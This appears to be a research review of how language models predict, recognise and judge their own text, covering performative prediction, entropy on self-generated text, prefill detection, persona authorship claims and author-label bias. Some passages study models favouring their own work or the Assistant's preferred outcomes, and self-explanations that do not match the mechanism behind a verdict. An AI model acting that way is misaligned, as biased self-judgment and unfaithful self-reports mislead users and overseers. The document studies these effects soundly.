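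A system that chose its output to be predictable would have no reason to overrate its own work, because certainty in "wrong" scores exactly as well as certainty in "correct". If it also considered how predictable later tokens would be, it might repeat one phrase over and over.

Training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for unwarranted certainty or for steering towards text that is easier to predict. Every token is already in the document, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and unwarranted certainty only raises the loss.

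### When predictions influence what happens

*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, argues that a predictor might learn to steer events if its predictions affected its future training data. Its example is a model that predicts the view from a camera in an AI laboratory where the staff read its predictions. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob may spread rumours about her and provoke the denunciation. If it predicts that she will support him, he may make peace with her and earn her support. Either prediction would come true, and the essay argues that the model would choose the one whose outcome was easier to predict.

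The author later added a note saying that the argument was wrong. Suppose the model gives outcome A a probability of 70% and outcome B 30%, and these predictions cause the outcomes to occur at those rates. The new training data then contains 70% A and 30% B. Training on it may make the model better at predicting the details of each outcome, but should not make B more common, even if B's details are easier to predict. The author still expects the model to give more weight to simpler outcomes, because they are easier for it to learn.

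A short calculation supports the retraction. If $p$ is the predicted probability of A and 70% of the data is A, the average loss for predicting the outcome is $-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$. Its slope at $p = 0.7$ is zero, so the average update is zero. Training would move $p$ towards certainty only if it also took account of how a change in $p$ would change the data, and ordinary training on a batch of examples does not.

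Training can settle on the worse of two accurate predictions. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time if its predicted probability is above 0.3, and never happens otherwise. Predictions of 0 and 0.9 would both be accurate, with average losses of 0 and 0.33 nats respectively. A model that starts at 0.5 and keeps adjusting towards the observed frequency will move to 0.9 and stay there.

A model can still become certain by accident. If developers repeatedly retrain it on a limited number of its own samples, the share of A will vary by chance from one round to the next. Once an outcome is missing from the samples, a model that fits them exactly never produces it again. If such a model starts out producing A 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of ending up producing only A and a 30% chance of ending up producing only B.

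The essay's original argument works better for a system that chooses its predictions by how well they will score, but such a system may be inaccurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every scoring rule that normally rewards only honest predictions can favor an inaccurate one when the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the predicted probability. The only accurate prediction is 0.5, which has an expected log loss of 0.69 nats. A prediction of 0.9 is inaccurate, because the true probability is then 0.86, but its expected loss is only 0.41 nats.

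Reinforcement learning can give a model an incentive to produce predictable text if the reward depends on predictability. Developers usually reward replies for being correct or helpful, but this can also make a model more certain of its next word, because raising the probability of one good answer lowers the entropy of its predictions. A chat model's low entropy on its own text may therefore come from rewards for good answers rather than from any incentive to be predictable.

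## The same poems scored under writing and rating prompts

A prompt can imply who wrote a passage without naming anyone. After "Please write a poem about the sea", the next words should be the predictor's own reply, whereas a request to rate a poem suggests that someone else wrote it. Marklová and colleagues (2026) scored the same poems after both kinds of request to see whether the probabilities differed.

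The base model Llama-3.1-8B wrote a 100-token poem on each of 1,089 topics. The same tokens were then scored again, once after a reworded request to write ("I would like you to write a poem about" the topic) and once after a request to rate the poem. The rating request served only as context for the poem, and the model never gave a rating.

The measure was the absolute difference between each token's probabilities under the two prompts, averaged over the poem. Rewording the writing request changed the probabilities by 0.010 on average, and replacing it with the rating request changed them by 0.034.

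They repeated the comparison with four writing prompts and three rating prompts. Each poem was scored under the prompt that produced it and under one other:

| Second prompt | Pairs of prompts | Mean absolute difference | Average over pairs | Correlation between the two sets of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another request to write | 12 | 0.010 to 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.988 to 0.998 |
| A request to rate | 12 | 0.028 to 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.973 to 0.982 |

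The rating requests therefore had about 1.8 times the effect of rewording. Four other models gave similar ratios: 2.09 for EuroLLM-9B, 1.72 for Gemma-2-9b-it, 1.53 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 2.11 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The ranges in the table don't overlap, so the direction of the result is solid for Llama, although the smallest effect of a rating request (0.028) is only 17% larger than the largest effect of a rewording (0.024). The size of the ratio is less certain because it depends on how different the rewordings are. Two of the writing prompts are near-paraphrases of each other, and without that pair, the average for rewording rises to 0.021 and the ratio falls to about 1.65.

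### Fixed words and a control for rewording

The experiment keeps the words fixed, which tests of grammar often can't do because they compare the probabilities of two different sentences. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, the correct form of a noun used to address someone is on average 0.46 tokens longer than the incorrect form. The extra length lowers the correct form's total log-probability, so the researchers also report totals divided by the number of tokens.

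The rewording control matters just as much, because any change to a prompt alters the probabilities a little. A difference of 0.034 can't be interpreted without knowing how much an unimportant rewording changes them.

### Why probabilities and not answers

Marklová and colleagues cite *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) as a reason to read a model's probabilities directly rather than show it a poem and ask how likely it would be to write it. For example, software can read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or an experimenter can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

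Hu and Levy compared the two methods in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, on tasks ranging from predicting a word to choosing the better of two sentences. Direct probabilities nearly always performed best. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. The models are now old, and Hu and Levy tried only three styles of question, without worked examples.

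In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran a similar comparison on 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Both methods were good at picking out the grammatical sentence, but they often picked different sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers also found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point.

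Models do no better at reporting their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software samples their words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), their reports were no more accurate than chance or another model's guesses. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that such reports follow the style of the text. After writing a "crazy" sentence on request, a model generally reports a high temperature regardless of the actual setting.

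A model's answers can still be a better measure of what it knows than its probabilities. In the grammar test by Song and colleagues, models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when questioned than when scored by probability. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that questions generally outperform direct probabilities in a test of implied meaning.

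Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, offers an explanation for some of these cases. He tested 17 models on where emphasis belongs. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Direct probabilities beat chance in every model, but the highest score, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences. Pasternak suggests that models seldom write such emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences less reliable but still lets a model compare the sentences when asked. When he replaced the capitals and italics with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write, accuracy fell more for direct probabilities than for the forced choice.

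This limits how well probabilities can test a model's knowledge. The poem experiment instead tests whether a prompt changes the model's predictions, and the probabilities are those predictions. If the model were asked about them, its answer would be another prediction, about what a speaker says when questioned.

### An ideal predictor would shift too

Marklová and colleagues liken their result to the human distinction between producing and perceiving language. But the two requests also give different evidence about who wrote the poem. A poem that follows a request to write one is a reply, perhaps from a chatbot, while a poem submitted for rating might come from a student, a competition or an anthology.

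The mixture formula shows how little it would take to produce the observed difference. Suppose the writing request makes it 80% likely that an AI wrote the poem, and the rating request makes it 30% likely. If an AI would use a certain word next with probability 0.20 and a human with probability 0.12, the predictions are

$$0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.184$$

$$0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.12 = 0.144$$

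The difference of 0.040 is slightly more than the average effect of a rating request, and all of it is an evidential shift. The figures are invented. Nobody knows the true evidential shift for these prompts, so the experiment can't show whether Llama shifted too much, too little or by the right amount.

For the instruction-tuned models, it also matters which turn of the chat contains the poem. If the poem is in the user's turn with the rating request, it appears as something the user supplied, so the comparison is between the model's own text and a user's. If it comes after the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, the Assistant is answering a rating request with a poem, so the comparison is between a suitable reply and an unsuitable one. The unsuitable reply should have a low probability at first, and Pasternak's point about unlikely output would then apply to the whole poem. Base Llama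 wasn't trained to treat one speaker's turn as its own, so this complication affects the replications more than the main result.

### What an absolute difference hides

The poems should be more probable under the writing prompt than under the rating prompt even if the model has no preference for its own work, because the model sampled them under the writing prompt. This difference alone would therefore not show favouritism.

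Suppose the next word can only be "moon" or "sea". The writing prompt gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the rating prompt gives each 0.5. If the model samples the word under the writing prompt, the average advantage of the writing prompt in log-probability is

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.08$$

If the software samples the word under the rating prompt, both weights become 0.5 and the result is −0.09, so the rating prompt now gives the higher log-probability on average. The size of this difference is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Whenever the software samples directly from the model's probabilities, the text has a higher log-probability, on average, under the prompt that produced it. This bias also applies to the rewording control, so it doesn't explain the ratio of 1.8. But an experimenter interested in the direction of the difference would need some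 text from another source, or poems that the model wrote under the rating prompt.

Marklová and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the sign, but their result then can't show which words the rating prompt favoured. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) shows how much an unsigned average could conceal. It rescores models' written reasoning under additional prompts, including a pair with opposite meanings. Under one of the pair, the 50 kinds of token with the most large rises in score accounted for 71,445 occurrences, and the 50 with the most large falls accounted for 72,021. Of these, 36 kinds appeared in both lists. Easily replaced words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore" dominated both, and the opposite prompt affected mostly the same words. If poems behave similarly, a large absolute difference may partly reflect how many of their words are easily replaced.

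Differences in probability also give little weight to rare words. Rises from 0.500 to 0.534 and from 0.001 to 0.035 are both differences of 0.034, but the first raises the log probability by 0.07 nats and the second by 3.56. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the log probability by 2.30 nats, but the absolute difference is only 0.0009. An unusual word that strongly suggests a particular author could therefore become ten times less probable without noticeably affecting the average.

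### Why the effect fades during the poem

In all five models, the rating prompt had its largest effect near the start of the poem. The effect then declined towards that of a rewording. It stayed clearly larger than the rewording's effect in Gemma and Qwen, but came closer to it in Llama, Mistral and EuroLLM.

Screening off would produce roughly this pattern, since each line gives more evidence about the kind of poem it is and leaves less for the request to add. But the speed at which the rating effect faded varied a lot. Marklová and colleagues fitted an exponential decay towards a constant level. For Llama, the part of the effect that fades took between 12 and 77 tokens to halve, depending on the pair of prompts.

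A prompt's effect can also fade without any inference about authors. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, placed the same human-written passage after two different prompts and measured how far apart the model's internal states were along the passage. The difference shrank even in untrained networks, and shuffling the sentences hardly changed the rate. Xiang attributes this to dilution. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and a prompt of fixed length gets a smaller share of that attention as the text grows.

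Xiang describes the decline as a power law, in which the difference after $t$ tokens is proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$. In the deeper layers of the smallest model, $\alpha$ was about 0.4 before training and 0.6 after. Between the 10th and the 100th token, the difference would therefore fall by 60% in the untrained network and by 75% in the trained one. Xiang measured internal states, so these rates don't apply directly to the probabilities of words in poems. But the difference fades even in the untrained network, which has learned nothing about authors, so fading alone is not evidence of screening off.

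The predictor's increasing confidence could also contribute. If the later lines of a poem repeat earlier ones, their tokens may have probabilities close to 1 under every prompt, so the probabilities can't differ much between prompts.

Dilution and confidence should each reduce the effects of a rating request and a rewording by similar proportions. Xiang found, for instance, that the traces of two unrelated prompts faded about as fast as those of two prompts that differed in one word. The ratio between the two effects would then stay near 1.8 throughout the poem. If the poem screens off what is special about a rating request, the ratio should instead fall towards 1.

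Llama's results for one of the four writing prompts allow a rough check, because the fitted curves for that prompt are fairly precise and have nearly levelled off by the 100th token. Their final levels average 0.023 for the rating requests and 0.015 for the rewordings, a ratio of 1.6, compared with 1.7 for the same prompt over the whole poem. The effect of the rating requests therefore weakened by roughly the same proportion as that of the rewordings, as expected from dilution. The results for the other writing prompts are inconclusive because many of their final levels are too uncertain.

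A lasting difference could still be an evidential shift. With a rating request, it may be more likely at every point that the poem is about to end and be followed by a score, and the earlier lines can't rule this out. If this lowers the probability of every other continuation by 3%, a token with a probability of 0.60 falls to 0.582. That difference of 0.018 is close to the final levels in Llama, and it would persist however clearly the poem revealed its author.

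### No sign of a motive

The rating prompt changed the predictions more than rewording did, but the results provide no evidence that an aim caused the change. Base Llama, whose training never rewarded its replies, also shows the effect, and its ratio of 1.80 is within the instruction-tuned models' range of 1.53 to 2.11. If post-training had given models a stake in their own writing, we might expect the ratio to be larger afterward. Comparing different models is a weak way to check this, and scoring the same model before and after post-training would be a better test.

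Marklová and colleagues say it is unclear how meaningful the difference is when the correlations are so high, and note that they tested only simple poems and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They don't claim to have found a motive. The model's score for the poem would be an obvious place to look for self-interest, but the experiment ended before the model could give one.

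## Chat models reading their own text and other models' text

The poem experiment varied the request and kept the poems the same. Testing whether a model treats its own writing differently requires varying the author, which Asvin G. and Lindsey did with five post-trained models. Each model answered the same 20 open questions, such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?", and then read its own answers and those of the other four. The researchers placed the answers in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text with no chat format, and recorded the entropy of the reading model's predictions.

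Each of the five models had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. This effect depends on the pairing of reader and author. Predictable writing by one model would have lowered the entropy of all five readers, and a reader that was more confident in general would have had lower entropy on all five authors.

The gap between a model's own text and other models' text was close to zero at 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. An extra 0.1 to 0.4 nats is like having 11% to 49% more equally likely words to choose from. The base model showed no gap.

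Asvin G. and Lindsey also report that entropy is three to four times lower when text is on-policy than when it is off-policy. Only part of that difference is due to authorship. Entropy falls mainly in the Assistant's turn, falls further when the model reads its own output there, and is lowest when the model is playing the default Assistant rather than another character.

Asvin G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, an open model with released versions from several stages of training, to find when the effect begins. Two methods were enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example replies, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two given replies. The second may also have extended the effect beyond the Assistant's turn. Both methods can work entirely with text from other sources, so the model doesn't need to have experienced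 the consequences of its own words. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising and have no full explanation. They leave open whether reinforcement learning on a model's own replies produces a different kind of recognition.

### How one unexpected word changes the next prediction

Part of the effect seems to come from a simple response to surprise. The researchers took a fixed context, added one token from a chosen rank in the model's own predictions, and measured how the entropy changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $S$ the token's surprise and $H'$ the entropy afterwards, the results roughly fit

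$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar for a chat model in a chat, the same model reading web pages, and its base model reading web pages. The constant $\beta$ was near zero for both models on web pages but strongly negative in the chat.

As an invented example, suppose $a$ is 0.3, $\beta$ is −0.2 in a chat and zero elsewhere, and the entropy is 1 nat. A token with a surprise of 1 nat, the expected amount, leaves the entropy at 1.0 on a web page but lowers it to 0.8 in a chat. A token with a surprise of 3 nats raises it to 1.6 on a web page and 1.4 in a chat.

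When the model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy, so surprise alone doesn't tend to raise the entropy. When the model reads another author's text, the surprise usually exceeds the entropy, which keeps the entropy higher than it is on the model's own text.

Entropy in a chat can't keep falling at the same rate for long. At 20% per token, it would drop from 1 nat to 0.11 after ten tokens. The chat measurements were all from the start of the reply, whereas the others were from passages of web text, so some of the difference may be due to position and not to the chat format.

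An ideal predictor would respond to surprise too. Suppose a passage is equally likely to be by a regular writer, who chooses among three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, or by an irregular one, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The mixture has an entropy of 0.82 nats. If the most likely word appears, the regular writer becomes more probable, and the entropy of the next such choice falls to 0.72. If one of the other words appears, the entropy rises to 0.98. The response to surprise could therefore be an inference about the author, which would also explain why the base model responds in the same way.

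To check that surprise causes the change, Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each token. They found patterns in the activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Shifting the activations towards the high-surprise patterns raised the entropy of the output, and shifting them towards the low-surprise patterns lowered it. The activations also contain a record of the model's current entropy, but changing this record across a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web pages.

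### Prefills that contradict a plan

The topic of a post-trained model's reply is often set before the model starts writing. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its base model each produced 50 replies to each of eight vague prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every prompt, the post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's.

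They then tested what happens when a prefill imposes a different topic. The model's answer to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting" began "Haggis is". They placed these words at the start of its reply to the same prompt, where they were on-policy, and at the start of its reply to the vague prompt about food, where they were not. The post-trained model had higher entropy in the second case, over roughly the next 300 tokens, and the base model showed the opposite pattern. (One sentence in the paper gives these directions the other way round. The figure's caption, the section's heading and the explanation of the base model's result all support the version given here.)

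The model had written the prefill, which was the same in both cases, so neither the wording nor the original author can explain the difference. But the prompts differed, and a vague prompt may leave more ways to continue even after the topic is fixed. The base model's entropy was lower after the vague prompt, which suggests that this isn't the main cause.

Llama-3.1-70B can also report whether someone has prefilled its reply. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the question and then report whether they had. In five of the eight domains, it reliably reported a prefill after short prefills on an imposed topic, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99.

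As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for the vague prompt with those for the matching specific prompt, so that the model's record of its plan agreed with the prefill. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five domains and to 0.16 in the other. They also made the opposite change, replacing the stored results with those for a prompt about something else when the model had freely chosen a topic. This produced false reports of a prefill in all eight domains for at least some timings of the swap.

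The swap still worked when made after the reply was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. The model therefore seems to compare its plan with the text only when it needs to answer the question. Swapping only the surprise and entropy patterns didn't change the verdict, while swapping everything else reproduced the full effect. So the model's explicit reports use a different mechanism from its response to surprise, and low entropy on a passage doesn't mean the model would claim to have written it.

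*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a related result, that models tell intended from unintended output by checking their earlier internal activity against the text. A model's explanation of its verdict may not describe this process. In one transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill about the colour blue, explaining that the opening was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had suggested looking for changes in style, but in the domains the researchers tested with swaps, the verdict depended on the planned topic.

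### Asking a model whether it wrote a passage

Prefill detection works while the model still has a record of its plan. That record is gone when the model is shown one of its old replies in a new conversation, and researchers disagree about how well models recognise their own writing in that case. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that most of them rarely identified any text as their own. Most scored below the 90% that a model would get by always answering that it hadn't written the passage. When asked which of the ten had written a passage, they did little better than chance.

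St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, show that how well models recognize their own text depends heavily on how they are asked. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code. The models were generally more accurate when they chose between two passages than when they judged one alone. They were also more accurate when the passages were in the user's turn than when each was in an Assistant's turn. Entropy on a model's own text is lowest in the Assistant's turn, but in this test the Assistant's marker also appeared above other models' passages, so a model that relied on the marker would have mistaken those passages for its own.

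A model may also score well without recognising its own text, because models tend to claim the text they think is better. Suppose a model always claims the better of two passages, and people's votes put it 100 points ahead of the other author on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their results against each other. Its passage should win 64% of the time, so that is how often it will be right. Against a model 100 points ahead of it, it will be right 36% of the time, and against an equal, 50%.

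The results partly follow this pattern. Accuracy was very high against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. When St. Amand and colleagues asked the models which passage was better instead of which was theirs, the answers to one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the answers to the other, depending on the type of text. But for pairs of passages in the user's turn, 21 of 23 models were above chance at an estimated rating difference of zero, 17 of them clearly. A general sense of quality doesn't explain that. Either the models recognise something of their own, or they rate their own style more highly than human voters do.

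Predictability is a useful clue to who wrote a passage only when the original prompt is available. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, compared models' one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles with the human originals. On the measure that Jabarian and Imas used for detectors, where guessing scores 50%, average surprise scored 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B when the model was given the article, but only 47.9% when it wasn't. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations scored over 99% in both cases.

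The summaries therefore contain a recognisable signal that average surprise misses. For Ministral-3-8B without the article, surprise scored only 32.3%, because the human summaries were usually more predictable than the model's own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that this model may have seen the human summaries in training. Their test compared each model's summaries only with human ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise AI writing in general rather than that model's in particular.

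### Authorship claims under 23 roles

Instructing a chat model to answer as a character other than the Assistant may change whether it claims to have written a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a companion paper by Asvin G., studies this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries in each of these roles and as the default Assistant, and the experiment recorded the probability that it would answer that it was the author.

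The default Assistant gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries. It gave about the same probability for the base model's summaries, so it may have been recognising text that it could have written. The probability was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and only 0.05 for the pirate's.

These claims are closely related to entropy. For each role $p$, the paper calculates

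$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

The entropy gap for each role is the model's average entropy when it reads the role's summaries as the default Assistant, minus its average entropy when it reads them in the role that wrote them. Across the 22 roles, this gap had a correlation of −0.81 with how often the Assistant claimed the role's text, so the Assistant tended to claim text less often when the text was less predictable to it relative to the role.

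The same formula fails for roles that are very unlike the Assistant. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model's entropy on some pirate text is 1.6 nats as the Assistant, 1.3 as a dragon and 0.9 as the pirate. The dragon's entropy is higher than the pirate's, so comparing those two predicts that the model will disclaim the text when playing the dragon. But it is lower than the Assistant's, so a comparison with the Assistant predicts that the model will claim the text. For distinctive roles such as the dragon, the comparison with the Assistant was much better at predicting the model's actual claims, even though the Assistant had nothing to do with the text.

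This may be why the claims are lopsided. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Of the 23 roles tried as the reference for comparison, the Assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive roles. It was a poor reference for roles close to itself, and no candidate worked consistently for the Assistant's own claims. Entropy also leaves much unexplained. A rule based on these comparisons had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims when tested on roles that weren't used to fit it.

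Asvin G. suggests that the model may be applying something like Bayes' rule with only two possible authors, its current role and the default Assistant. The instructions name the current role, and the Assistant is always available, but nothing prompts the model to consider a pirate. This is speculative, but it would explain the excessive claims. An ideal reader playing the dragon would also consider the pirate as a possible author.

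Comparing a text's probability under different authors also helps explain why the model denies writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy on them is very low. If a passage has a log-probability of −5 whether the model or someone else is quoting it, its predictability is not evidence of who wrote it. A summary with a log-probability of −40 if the model wrote it and −60 if someone else did is much harder to predict, but it gives 20 nats of evidence that the model wrote it. The model could also simply remember who wrote the Declaration.

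One test in the paper changed the role in the prompt while keeping the words of the answer fixed. The model first answered a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The same answers were two to three times as surprising over their first 20 tokens when the prompt described a helpful assistant instead of the original role. The difference had shrunk by the 80th token, as screening off would predict.

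The surprise of the first token is puzzlingly high, at 15 to 22 nats even under the original prompt. The paper attributes this to high entropy at the start of an answer, but Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens limits the entropy to 11.8 nats. The scoring may have used a slightly different format from the one in which the model wrote the answers.

### A direction in the activations for authorship claims

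Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, examined the internals of a smaller model. They showed it one passage at a time and compared the probabilities it gave that it had written each one. The probability was higher for its own text than for human text in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the collection, where guessing would give 50%. The base model performed at chance on all four collections.

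They took 290 pairs of passages, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had identified correctly. They subtracted the model's average activations on the human passages from its average activations on its own, which gave a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of this direction in the middle layers made the model claim every passage as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Removing the direction altogether reduced its claims from about 50% to under 30%. The same changes had little effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task.

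The researchers also added the direction only while the model read the passage, not while it answered. This changed whether the model claimed to have written the passage and, when it had to choose between two passages, which one it picked. Cheerful, conversational texts activated the direction most strongly, and unpleasant or highly technical texts activated it least. So the model may be judging whether a passage resembles the replies that post-training encouraged. That resemblance is useful evidence of authorship, but another writer's text could have it too.

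Predictability had little to do with these judgements. The model predicted its own passages much better than the human ones, yet the correlation between relative predictability and its choices never exceeded 0.16. The −0.81 in the role experiment is not directly comparable, because it is based on averages for 22 roles with very different styles, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery compared individual passages and used a much smaller model.

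Entropy can nevertheless affect individual claims of authorship in the larger Llama model. In an appendix to the role experiment, shifting the model's activations along a direction associated with low entropy raised its probability of claiming a human-written summary as its own from 0.16 to 0.99. Shifting them only on the instructions before the summary produced most of this effect, raising the probability to 0.71. A large shift on the summary's tokens, in either direction, made the model deny writing even its own text. The shift seems to change how readily the model claims a passage more than how it reads the passage.

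### Calibrated confidence or a special relation

One reading of these results is that a post-trained model is confident about its own text because that text is predictable. Post-training narrows the range of the Assistant's replies, so a good predictor's predictions should have low entropy in the Assistant's turn and become less certain when the words differ from what the Assistant usually writes.

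Under this interpretation, the model needs no concept of itself. A predictor trained equally heavily on Brunel's letters might show the same drop in entropy when reading them. The interpretation explains the role of the chat format and why the base model responds to surprise in the same way. It is also consistent with the effect appearing after training on text from other sources and growing with model size, since a larger network can learn finer differences between authors.

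The other reading is that post-training gives a model a special relation to its own output. Prefill detection is good evidence of this in one sense, because the model compares the text with a plan it formed before writing, and it has no such plan for another author's text. But the model used that plan to answer a question about a prefill correctly, as an accurate predictor with access to it would. This reading also makes it easier to explain why the Assistant serves as a standard of comparison, though that may only reflect how often the model has played that character.

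Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that the directions inside the network that represent surprise and entropy in the base model mostly stay similar when the post-trained model reads web pages, but change when it writes its own replies. This could mean that the model processes its own text in a special way. However, the replies differ from the web pages in subject, style and format as well as authorship, and any of these differences could explain the change.

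The Assistant's preferences may also affect predictions about somebody else's words. *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, an essay from the research organisation Eleos, discusses an experiment by Marks and colleagues. In the experiment, a user's message says a coin toss will decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which leads to the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time.

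A fair coin gives no reason for this. If anything, someone who writes such a message probably wants to see how the model handles the harmful task, which should make tails more likely. The model could be favouring the outcome the Assistant would prefer, or post-training may have made harmful requests less probable everywhere, without any preference about the toss. The essay concludes that the evidence on whether models privilege the Assistant "is not in".

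The entropy gap is not itself evidence of self-interest, because a model can be as certain of "wrong" as of "correct". Whether the model also prefers its own work is a separate question about its judgements.

Comparing entropy with actual surprise would help separate the two readings. Suppose a model has an average entropy of 0.5 nats on its own answers and 0.7 on another model's. If its average surprise is also 0.5 and 0.7, its confidence is calibrated on average for both authors, and the gap needs no further explanation. If its average surprise is 0.7 on both, the extra confidence on its own answers is unwarranted. The comparison must use answers from an earlier conversation or answers moved to the user's turn, because sampling makes entropy and average surprise agree in the original context.

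Most of the detailed experiments used Llama models from 2024 and short, simple prompts, so the findings may not apply to newer systems, even for the user's turn. In the Eleos essay's informal tests, Gemma 4 31B often couldn't continue a user's message normally, and either repeated one word endlessly or began answering as the Assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey also didn't test models working as agents, whose own words alternate with web pages, files and the output of other programs. A model that mistook one of these for its own text could become more confident about it without good reason.

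## Identical passages judged under different author names

A reader who can't visit a bridge has good reason to ask who wrote the report on it. The claim "The east pier is sound" is more credible coming from an engineer who has inspected the pier than from a chatbot that hasn't. But the reader can judge how clearly the report is written from the text alone, because the author's name doesn't affect its clarity.

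People don't separate the two questions very well. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) mentions an experiment in which referees rated the same paper higher for novelty, relevance and clarity when a Nobel laureate was named as the author. The name might be some evidence of novelty to a referee who doesn't know the whole field, but it is hard to see how it could be evidence of clarity.

Still, a name may properly have a small effect on a judgement of quality, because readers misjudge what they read. Suppose one author's work averages 7 out of 10 and another's averages 6, and each author's pieces vary around the average with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1. A careful reader's impression $r$ of a piece is off by a typical error $\tau$ of 0.5. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the quality of a piece by an author with average $\mu$ is

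$$\frac{\sigma^2 r + \tau^2 \mu}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2} = 0.8\,r + 0.2\,\mu$$

Swapping the names should therefore change the mark by 0.2 points. The swap should change it by 0.8 points for someone who skims, with an error of 2 points, and should not change the mark for a reader who makes no errors.

### A mark is not the probability of a passage

In the experiments below, a model gives a passage a mark or chooses between two passages. These judgments differ from the passage's probability, since a dull sentence can be highly probable and still deserve a low mark. The cap on how much a label can add to a passage's log-probability therefore doesn't apply to marks.

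The mark a model gives a passage is also predicted text. A model trained on many reviews may predict the mark a typical reviewer would give, and reviewers are influenced by authors' names. Such a model could predict reviewers' marks accurately while misjudging the passage's quality. If the task is to predict a reviewer's mark, the author's name should affect the prediction as it would affect the reviewer's mark.

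### Human and AI labels on the same stories

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the same material to measure how author labels affect people's and models' judgments. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Judges chose which version better matched the style. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. In a second study, 14 models wrote versions and all 14 judged them.

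The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's passage:

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's passages | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

A swap changes both labels, so either label alone may account for only part of the effect. The original labels also contained some real evidence, because they named Queneau, whose book supplied the styles, and a passage by him could reasonably be expected to match them better. But the effect was about the same size in a follow-up with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and in another that described the AI as "award-winning".

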